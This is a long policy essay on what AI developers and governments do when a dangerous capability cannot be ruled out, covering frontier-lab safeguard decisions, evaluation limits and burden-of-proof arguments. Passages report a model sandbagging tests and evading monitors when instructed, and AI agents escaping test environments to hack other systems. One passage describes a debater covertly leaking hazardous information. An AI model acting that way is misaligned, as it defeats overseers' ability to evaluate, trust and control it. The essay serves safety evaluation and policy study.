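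Holland and colleagues' point also applies to debates about dangerous abilities, though they do not discuss weapons. The verdict that a model cannot help an amateur make a certain virus is safe to publish, but the transcript of the debate may not be. Alice might defend the claim by going through the known routes and explaining where each one fails. Even if everything she says is true, a reader could learn which route came closest and which step is missing. If Bob wins, the transcript contains a working method. An untrustworthy debater could also deliberately pass such information to somebody who reads the transcript later.

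Holland and colleagues propose also letting Bob challenge a run of reports that all lean the same way. The judge then averages the errors over recent rounds. Averaging over 100 rounds can detect a steady shift about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single round. In their analysis, an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice whose steady shift exceeds the new limit wins less than 1% of the time. The check gives the judge more work and catches only this kind of signal, so it would not stop the leak in the list example, where the debater does nothing wrong.

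Assessors can also restrict who sees the transcript, although outsiders then have to take the verdict on trust. Another option is to keep debates short. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a single critique helped about as much as a full debate, so on tasks like theirs the judge would lose little by stopping there.

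## What developers and governments do when an ability cannot be ruled out

In early 2025 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* explained that companies had been relying on low test scores to justify releases, and the scores were rising fast. Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024. By September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that human experts scored with internet access. A score this high doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but a developer can't use it to argue that the model is harmless. Lawrence Chan of METR expected companies to argue instead that a capable model could do no damage while they watched it closely, but he thought they were "not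 at all" ready to do so.

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each applied the safeguards they had planned for models that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, though neither had proof that its model could do so. Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4, released in May, and OpenAI applied them to ChatGPT agent, a system released in July that can browse the web and run programs.

### Two precautionary decisions

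Anthropic was following its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which set out how the company would add safeguards as its models became more capable. The policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To keep the ordinary safeguards, the company had to show that the model was unlikely to reach this threshold. If it was "unable to make the required showing", it had to act as though the model had reached it.

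For this showing, Anthropic had to do four things. It had to make a compelling case that it had not left out any threat carrying substantial risk, and provide strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to demonstrate that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results from a version of the model without safety training. Finally, it had to forecast informally how much test results might improve before the next round. The first and third requirements are universal negatives, like those in the safety case templates. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated long periods in which it could not rule out the risk even though a model was not demonstrably close to the threshold.

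A new model needed the full assessment only if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had it. This meant an improvement equivalent to four times the training compute, or six months of progress in elicitation. A model below both thresholds needed no further testing, so an earlier finding of inability carried over to it.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes tests of Opus 4 that included uplift trials on acquiring biological weapons, red-teaming by experts, virology questions and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders. The deciding evidence was that Opus 4 did clearly better on the most important tests than the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for the stronger safeguards, though it had not determined that the model needed them. In its announcement, the company said that it might relax the safeguards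 if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Anthropic still had to show that its model lacked a more dangerous ability. It ruled out the need for the next set of safeguards, which are meant for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Its security also depended partly on this claim. The stronger safeguards it had adopted were not meant to keep out state hackers who specifically targeted the company, because the tests were supposed to confirm that the model would add little to what such attackers could already do.

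OpenAI presented its decision as a choice. Its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed results:

- On 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier OpenAI models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%.
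- On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than any earlier OpenAI model tested but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%.
- On ten very hard questions that required searching the literature, it answered four correctly, whereas o3 averaged 1.5.
- Seven biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could help trained users considerably, but some of its mistakes could have set a semi-experienced person back by months.

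OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent had the dangerous ability but had "decided to treat" it as High, and it used the same wording for GPT-5. Models before the agent had already been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several minor improvements could together bring a model to the threshold. This reasoning is a good answer to the weakness in Anthropic's rule, which required no full assessment after a small improvement. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without such safeguards.

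OpenAI gave doubt less weight in cybersecurity than in biology. The system card puts the agent below the High threshold for cybersecurity, partly because the agent could not break into a simulated online shop in 30 attempts without help. By the 3/n rule, 30 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 10%, and OpenAI described its cybersecurity results as likely lower bounds. OpenAI had some reason to treat the two areas differently, since the agent was no better at hacking than o3, while in biology OpenAI saw a small improvement in models already near the threshold. But the example shows that "no definitive evidence" leads to stronger safeguards only when the company already thinks the threshold is near.

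### From doubt to proof

By February 2026 Anthropic was describing biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risks were low, but the results were not a strong argument that the risks were high either (Anthropic, 2026). A long laboratory trial Anthropic supported did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such a trial finished. Anthropic could act on this doubt itself, but found the doubt a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act.

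The outcome was clearer for hacking ability. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the level above. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

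Without waiting for proof, OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, added protection for the weights, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

The proof came 25 days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's V8 that became public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account. OpenAI now said Astra "meets" the threshold.

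These exploits prove the ability in particular cases, but the threshold refers to "many" systems and the published examples cover only a few, so OpenAI still had to generalise from them. That seems reasonable because browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software.

OpenAI released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra, at first limiting access to its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The case for release depended on safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Other defences, such as classifiers that look for misuse, must catch the remaining 8.5%.

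Anthropic had also stopped arguing that its best model was too weak to be dangerous. In June 2026 it released one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5, the general version, and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. It wrote in the Fable 5 announcement that the abilities of such models "pose a substantial risk of uplift".

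### The claims of inability that remain

Shlegeris's prediction has not come true for every danger. Companies still argue that their models have not reached the highest thresholds or some of the lower ones.

Under Version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic could rule out dangerous ability in AI research by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This test is cautious, but it cannot rule out the ability once models can do the tasks. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the first threshold for AI research, which is being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage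 by the model, which would otherwise have been required only if the model had crossed the threshold.

Later in the year, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was "not close" to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, but by then it was using a different threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. It is easier to show that a model falls short of this threshold than to show that it cannot replace one junior researcher.

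Anthropic also concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to design a new biological or chemical weapon. An outside review by MCNAIR notes that this conclusion depended heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of for this threshold was a test of RNA sequence design from May 2026.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November in two versions, Astra and the smaller Sol. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's determination that both meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology, and that only Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. The wording has changed from "treat as" to "meet", but OpenAI is still claiming inability when it says that Sol falls short of High in self-improvement and that both models are below Critical in biology.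 Mowshowitz doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating in biology but is "not so confident that they don't".

Some of the biology tests for GPT-6.2 involve tasks quite far from weapons development. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. In another, it plans changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. Although a good score would be a warning, developers could infer little from a poor one about what the model could do for a weapons programme.

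Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, makes low scores harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could sandbag without being caught. It did so under instruction, and OpenAI found it better behaved overall than its predecessor. But monitoring that misses sandbagging provides little evidence that a low score reflects low ability.

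### What the company frameworks require

The companies differ in what they have promised to do when tests leave the question open.

| Framework | What leads to stronger safeguards | When the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Version 2.2 (2025) | Failure to show that the model is far enough below a threshold | The company must act as though the model has passed it |
| Anthropic, Version 3.4 (July 2026) | For sabotage, a plausible risk; for automated research, the company's decision that a model has the ability | The company explains its judgment in a public risk report |
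| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | The company's decision that a model meets a threshold or should be treated as meeting it | The company has acted on doubt in biology (2025) and cybersecurity (2026) |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | A test result at an "alert threshold" set below the dangerous level | The company assesses how close the model is |

Anthropic has therefore moved away from the clearest rule of the four. Version 3.4 keeps its existing biology safeguards in place, so whether they apply no longer depends on doubts about a new model. But it has no general rule that a model must be treated as having an ability unless it is shown to lack it. Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophes significantly more likely, but says it cannot commit to meeting this standard alone. It will delay development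 to meet the standard only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of AI development. The new policy does require Anthropic to admit when a model poses significant risk, even if rival models are just as dangerous.

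OpenAI set a precedent by acting twice when it could not rule out an ability, but it called the first decision "precautionary", which leaves it room to decide differently next time. Google DeepMind acts when a model demonstrates a lesser ability than the one it fears. This works if models reliably reach the alert threshold well before the dangerous level. For scheming, where an early warning might come too late, DeepMind published the inability argument that outside reviewers later criticised.

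### What governments require

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is capable enough to pose a systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, even if the European Commission has not shown that the model has a dangerous ability. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission may reject the argument.

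The code of practice sets out one way to meet those duties, including the requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation described earlier. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their sale (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An outside regulator can therefore test a claim of inability without relying on the developer's results. The first cases may instead concern AI agents that escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after both disclosed such incidents.

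California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Anthropic describes them, require leading developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Neither law specifies which abilities a developer must rule out or how strong the evidence must be. A company could therefore comply with a framework that requires action only after a dangerous ability is proven, or with one that requires action when one cannot be ruled out.

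The US government moved towards case-by-case control in June 2026. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release, and said explicitly that it did not require licensing. But *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

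When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it published tests of a reported technique for getting the model to find and exploit software flaws. Several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit in the report. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any hacking ability unique to its strongest models.

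The tests covered only that one technique, and it is unclear how much evidence a developer needs to satisfy the government. According to The Information (2026), in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework.

### What outside evaluators can see

Outsiders who test a model before release depend on the developer for access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested ChatGPT agent in 2025, had to enter questions by hand through the chat window. During the tests, the agent apparently began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of running long searches. It then scored below o3 on some questions. Anyone who saw only those scores could have mistaken a technical problem for a lack of ability.

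SecureBio had much better access to GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says the team could test a version with all its biological safeguards removed, and others with some or all of them in place. The team had 18 days between first access and its final report, and OpenAI released the model four days after the report. The team found that an early version without the external filters rarely refused to help with evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The testers found no clear jump in biological ability, but they had only 18 days, while the laboratory trial of novices lasted eight weeks and an attacker can keep trying for as long as the model is available.

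Outside reviewers can also examine the developer's reasoning. Under Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers of a risk report receive an almost unredacted copy and have 30 days to publish their comments. They may not reveal confidential information but are otherwise free to criticise. Anthropic has to commission such a review only if the public report leaves out important information and the company has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic wrongly concluded that a model did not cross the threshold, it would not have to commission a review, though a trust that helps oversee the company could still ask for one.

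## Who should bear the burden of proof

Tests often end as SecureBio's did, without a clear sign of a new danger or proof that there isn't one. Somebody still has to decide whether to release the model, and a burden of proof is a rule for making that decision.

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of production is the duty to put evidence forward, and the party with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be, such as "more likely than not" in most civil cases.

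Arguments about AI often treat the three as one, but a government can settle each separately. For example, it could make developers publish all their test results and still allow every release that nobody has shown to be dangerous. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends duties to produce evidence, such as risk assessments and documentation, on the grounds that they are far lighter than rules about what a developer may release. It adds that the largest developers have already publicly committed to the most demanding of these duties.

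### When the burden changes the decision

Let B be the benefit of releasing a model, H the harm to expect if it has a certain dangerous ability, and p the probability that it does. A simple rule is to release the model if

p × H < B

which is the same as p < B/H. If the benefit is worth $500 million and the harm $10 billion, the limit is 5%, so the standard of proof is 95% confidence that the model lacks the ability. (The figures are invented, and nobody can price a pandemic this neatly.)

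The burden of persuasion matters when the evidence supports a range of values for p and the limit falls inside that range. If everyone agreed on p, the rule would give an answer without it. In the earlier example, assessors think a model has a 30% chance of being able to write a certain exploit. Suppose experts disagree about how often the test finds that ability.

| Test result | How often the test finds the ability | Probability that the model has it | If the developer bears the burden | If critics bear it |
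|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 90% to 99% | 0.4% to 4.1% | Release | Release |
| Failure | 50% to 95% | 2.1% to 17.6% | Do not release | Release |
| Checked success | Any | Almost 100% | Do not release | Do not release |

The burden of proof matters only when a disagreement is too wide for the evidence to settle. Such disagreements are probably common, because many tests barely change the odds. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works through a test of whether a model gives harmful answers at an unacceptable rate of one in 1,000 or an acceptable rate of one in 2,000. None of the 520 prompts produces a harmful answer. This result multiplies the odds of the unacceptable rate by 0.77, so somebody who thought that rate was 50% likely would now think it about 44% likely. Cutting the odds by a factor of 20 would take about 6,000 prompts with no harmful answers.

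One way to choose who bears the burden is to compare the worst mistakes. In the disputed case, releasing the model could be wrong by up to $1.26 billion (17.6% of $10 billion, minus the benefit), while withholding it could be wrong by at most $290 million. That favours putting the burden on the developer. But if the estimates ran from 0.5% to 6%, the worst mistakes would be $100 million for releasing and $450 million for withholding, which favours putting it on the other side. The 5% limit already accounts for the size of the harm, so that size alone is not enough to determine who should bear the burden. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* similarly treats burdens of proof as a means to other goals, such as giving more weight to avoiding certain harms.

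### Why developers should carry it

Developers have the model, the test records and the staff who know the model best. They also earn money from the release, while other people bear much of the risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) borrows an argument from Judge Christopher Weeramantry's dissent at the International Court of Justice in 1995, when New Zealand tried to revive its case against French nuclear tests. Weeramantry thought it logical to reverse the burden of proof when harm may be irreversible, because the party causing the threat may hold most of the information about it.

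Waiting is also more valuable when a release is irreversible, because a developer who has published the weights can no longer wait for more evidence before deciding. Suppose three more months of tests would settle whether the model has the ability, but the delay would reduce the benefit from $500 million to $460 million. Even at the lowest estimate of 2.1%, waiting is worth about $450 million on average, compared with $290 million for releasing at once.

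Outsiders who have to prove a danger may never get the evidence they need. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026), a study of lawsuits about AI and other automated systems, describes how people must justify a request for access with information that only access would give them. Courts declined to compel disclosure in 21 of 24 US proceedings in which one side wanted the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA evidence. After a court ordered access to a similar program's code, experts found that it left out some of the less informative DNA data, which could make a defendant look more likely to be guilty. The program's documentation had not disclosed this omission.

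Placing the burden of proof on developers does not make their evidence impartial. In one TrueAllele case, the program's creator had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies that supported it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that developers demonstrate safety, but also that governments build the expertise to check their claims.

It also has to be clear which organisation carries the burden. Google DeepMind's argument about scheming covered use inside Google, and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that customers who buy the model do not get Google's oversight with it. They then have to argue for the safety of their own products while knowing less about the model than Google does. The paper recommends that developers supply a safety justification with each model,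 as makers of safety-critical parts do in other industries. An inability argument that did not depend on oversight would be especially useful to customers.

The main objection to making developers prove that a model cannot do something is that nobody can fully prove a universal negative, so the requirement amounts to a ban. Some supporters partly concede this. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) calls for developers to make an affirmative safety case before they pass certain thresholds, but accepts that watertight cases for very advanced models may be impossible before training. It concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

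Supporters can reply that the objection is about the standard of proof, not about who bears the burden. A developer could be required to be 95% sure rather than certain. If it cannot show even to that standard that its model lacks a capability, it can still argue that its safeguards are strong enough. This is a good reply if the standard is reasonable, but it does not defend every standard that supporters propose. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that no AI product should go on sale until people fully understand its potential harms, a requirement that no developer could meet.

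### Why critics should carry it

On the opposite view, it seems fairer to ask the critic for proof, because the critic's claim is easier to prove. A critic who is right can settle the matter with one working exploit, while a developer who is right could keep testing forever without settling it.

Delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) cite an estimate that new drugs accounted for at least two-thirds of the 0.6 years of life expectancy that elderly Americans gained between 1996 and 2003. If AI speeds up medical research, holding back a harmless model could lead to deaths too. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who says that AI is certain to bring large benefits, while there is no agreement that it threatens human existence.

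In 2010, ruling on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* favours a reversal but admits that the idea does not yet have enough international support.

However, critics can prove a danger only if they have access to the model, enough time and a safe way to demonstrate it. Nobody should produce a dangerous virus to prove that a model is dangerous. Proof also comes too late if the developer has already published the weights.

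Defenders of this position could answer that critics need better access rather than a lighter burden. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Schaffer v. Weast*, in which parents challenged a school district's plan for their disabled son. According to JURIST's *Special education burden of proof ruling* (2005), the court started from the ordinary rule that the side bringing a claim loses if it fails to prove it. The parents argued that the school knew more than they did. Wrightslaw's *How Will Schaffer v. Weast Affect You?* quotes the court's reply that the law's procedural protections left the school with "no unique informational advantage".

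Better access would help AI critics a great deal. Cen and colleagues suggest that one kind of access can often replace another, so someone who cannot inspect a model's internals might learn as much from unlimited queries, user logs and enough computing power. But access does not make harm reversible. Even Cass Sunstein, whose book *Laws of Fear* is a well-known attack on the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

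### A burden that moves back and forth

A third option is to give each side a task it can finish. The developer first shows that it made a serious effort to draw out the ability and failed. A critic must then name a plausible way the model could still cause the harm, and the developer must respond to it. In the earlier power company example, the developer would present the results of the hacking challenges, and the critic would point out that the model might trick a maintenance contractor into revealing a password. The developer would then have to test the model's ability to phish or show that a stolen password would be useless.

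Courts also sometimes shift the burden of proof. *Causality and Association* (2007) cites the American case *Ybarra v. Spangard*, in which a patient woke from an operation with an unrelated injury. He had been unconscious and could not say who had caused it, so the court required the surgical team to explain. In the British case *Wilsher*, by contrast, a baby's injury had several possible causes, and the court did not make the defendant prove that something other than the treatment had caused it.

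Clymer and colleagues recommend putting an AI model "on trial". The developer would write a safety case, and outside experts would write a "risk case" against it. Ideally, the two sides would then have several exchanges and a discussion in person.

This arrangement protects people only from strategies that somebody names. If the critics have the same blind spots as the developer, they will run out of objections while a strategy that neither side has thought of remains. They could also raise so many low-effort objections that the developer never finishes answering them.

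Both problems have partial remedies. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators fund red teams so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case. Assessors could test the critics' skill on models with known hidden abilities. They could also require critics to make each objection specific enough to test, or to explain why testing it would be unsafe.

But moving the burden back and forth settles only who must produce evidence next. If the developer's answer to the phishing objection is inconclusive, one side still has to lose. It makes sense for the developer to lose when it wants to publish the weights, because a critic who finds a better argument a month later would be too late to stop the release. When the model stays on the developer's servers, a regulator can allow a limited release and withdraw it if a critic succeeds, so there is a better case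 for resolving doubt in the developer's favour.

### Negatives in court

The law does not excuse people from proving a claim just because it is negative. A patient who sues a surgeon for negligence has to prove that the surgeon did not take reasonable care. To decide who bears the burden, courts consider who has the evidence, what is usually true and which mistake would be worse. Stevens (2005) noted in a separate opinion in *Schaffer v. Weast* that no single principle settles the question in every case.

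Courts usually deal with negative claims that are much narrower than a claim of inability. A claim about the surgeon's conduct covers one operation on one day, which witnesses can describe. A claim that a model cannot write an exploit covers methods that nobody has invented yet.

The civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", would also be far too weak. It would let a developer release a model with a 49% chance of having the dangerous ability. Under the decision rule, that is acceptable only if the harm is no more than about twice the benefit.

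### Drugs that nobody had proved unsafe

American drug law moved the burden of proof to companies after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. In 1938 Congress required companies to report on the safety of new drugs before selling them, and since 1962 they have also had to show that the drugs work.

The statistical tests that drug companies use for side effects can still leave much of the burden of proof on critics. The American statistician Irwin Bross gave the reason in the title of a 1985 paper, *Why Proof of Safety Is Much More Difficult Than Proof of Hazard*. A usual test assumes that a drug causes no extra harm and checks whether the data contradict this. If they do not, people may conclude that the drug is safe, although the trial may have been too small to detect any harm.

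A trial of the painkiller Vioxx shows how a conclusion can depend on who has to prove their case. Among 2,586 patients, those taking Vioxx had 1.18 times the risk of serious blood clots in the first 18 months, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 2.15. A critic who had to prove harm would have failed, because the interval includes 1, which means no difference. A company that had to prove that Vioxx raised the risk by no more than half would also have failed, because the interval extends past 1.5. Over the whole trial, the risk was 1.92 times as high, and the interval excluded 1. The manufacturer withdrew Vioxx in 2004.

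Some regulators now start by assuming harm. The European guidance on testing pesticides, *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees*, does this for field studies, so the company has to show that any effect is small enough. *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects*, on genetically modified crops, argues that assuming harm gives whoever wants to demonstrate safety a reason to run large, careful experiments. A small study has a wide confidence interval, which helps a company if critics must prove harm but hurts it if the company must prove safety.

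An assessor who elicits a model's abilities poorly gets a low score rather than a wide confidence interval, so careless work can look like strong evidence of inability. Senn (1993) described a similar problem in trials meant to show that a new treatment is equivalent to an old one. Such a trial can prove that it was able to detect a difference only by detecting one, in which case it has not shown equivalence. A rule that only requires developers to show low scores would therefore reward poor elicitation. Developers should also have to show that their tests find abilities that are present, for instance by trying them on models with hidden abilities.

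A drug trial also estimates the effect on typical patients, who are not trying to make the drug dangerous. Attackers search for the prompt or tool that works, so an average over ordinary users is of little use in predicting what attackers can get a model to do.

In 1969, a US Food and Drug Administration committee justified calling certain drugs safe on the grounds that their benefits were large enough compared with their risks (Mayo, 1985). It did not claim that the drugs had no hazards. Mayo notes that the committee's evaluations raised controversial policy questions, including what "safe" meant when used this way and what the double negative "no proof of unsafety" meant. An AI developer could similarly admit that it cannot rule out harm and defend a model's release on its benefits. However, the people who take a drug get most of its benefits and bear most of its risks, which is not true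 of a model that might help somebody start a pandemic.

### Iraq and the weapons that were not there

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and prove that it had done so. In January 2003, the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported in *An Update on Inspection* that Iraq had let his team into every site it asked to see. But he told the council that Iraq also had to hand over any forbidden items or give credible evidence that none remained.

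Iraq had submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages, which Blix thought did little to answer the open questions. For example, Iraq had said it used 19,500 chemical bombs in the 1980s, but an air force document recorded only 13,000. Iraqi officials argued that they should get the benefit of the doubt if there was no evidence against them. Blix would not presume either that the weapons existed or that they did not.

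Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq probably had chemical weapons stockpiles and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, investigators found no substantial stockpiles and no sign of the programme. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the result of a US presidential inquiry, says that analysts had "shifted the burden of proof" by requiring evidence that Iraq did not have weapons. They then treated contrary evidence as deception. When Iraq said that some aluminium tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, although the tubes matched those in Iraq's already declared rockets in dimensions and material.

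The analysts had reasons to be suspicious. In 1990 they had not detected a coordinated nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and they relied too much on that when they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected. In 2002 they made the opposite mistake and gave too little weight to the lack of evidence.

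People can use a burden of proof to decide what to do when they are in doubt, but not to decide what is true. The Security Council could hold Iraq responsible for missing records without concluding that Iraq had weapons, and a company can treat a model as dangerous as a precaution without concluding that it is. Assessors who see every low score as sandbagging are repeating the Iraq analysts' mistake. If a weak model and a sandbagging one would be equally likely to get the same low score, that score should not change the estimated probability that the model has the ability.

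The comparison has limits. Iraq had once possessed these weapons, so in principle it could have produced records of destroying them, but a developer has no such records for an ability its model never had. The inspectors were also looking for physical objects, whereas a model could gain a new ability next month if somebody wrote a better scaffold. And the Iraqi government, which had to supply the proof, was itself suspected of hiding something. Even when an AI developer cooperates fully, its model may deliberately underperform on tests.

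### The burden built into a debate

The rules of a debate between AI systems also assign a burden of proof. In the debate about software exploits, Alice wins unless Bob names a method that works, so Bob has to produce the evidence and loses if it is inconclusive. A developer that used these rules to justify a release would be putting the burden on critics, even if its policy required it to prove safety.

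Assessors can reverse the burden of proof by making Alice present an argument for inability and letting Bob win if he finds a serious flaw in it, even if he has no working method. Alice will then lose some debates in which she is right, as she does when the rules reject unstable arguments. Assessors can also leave the verdict open when Bob finds a flaw but no method, and use a separate rule to decide on the release, so that what the debate established is kept separate from who should lose.

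The scoring also sets a standard of proof, because the penalty for a failed objection determines how confident Bob must be before he objects. To make him object at 5% confidence, the limit in the example of the $10 billion harm, the assessors would have to set the penalty at 1/19 of the reward for a successful objection. They would then have to pay for testing many objections that turn out to be wrong.
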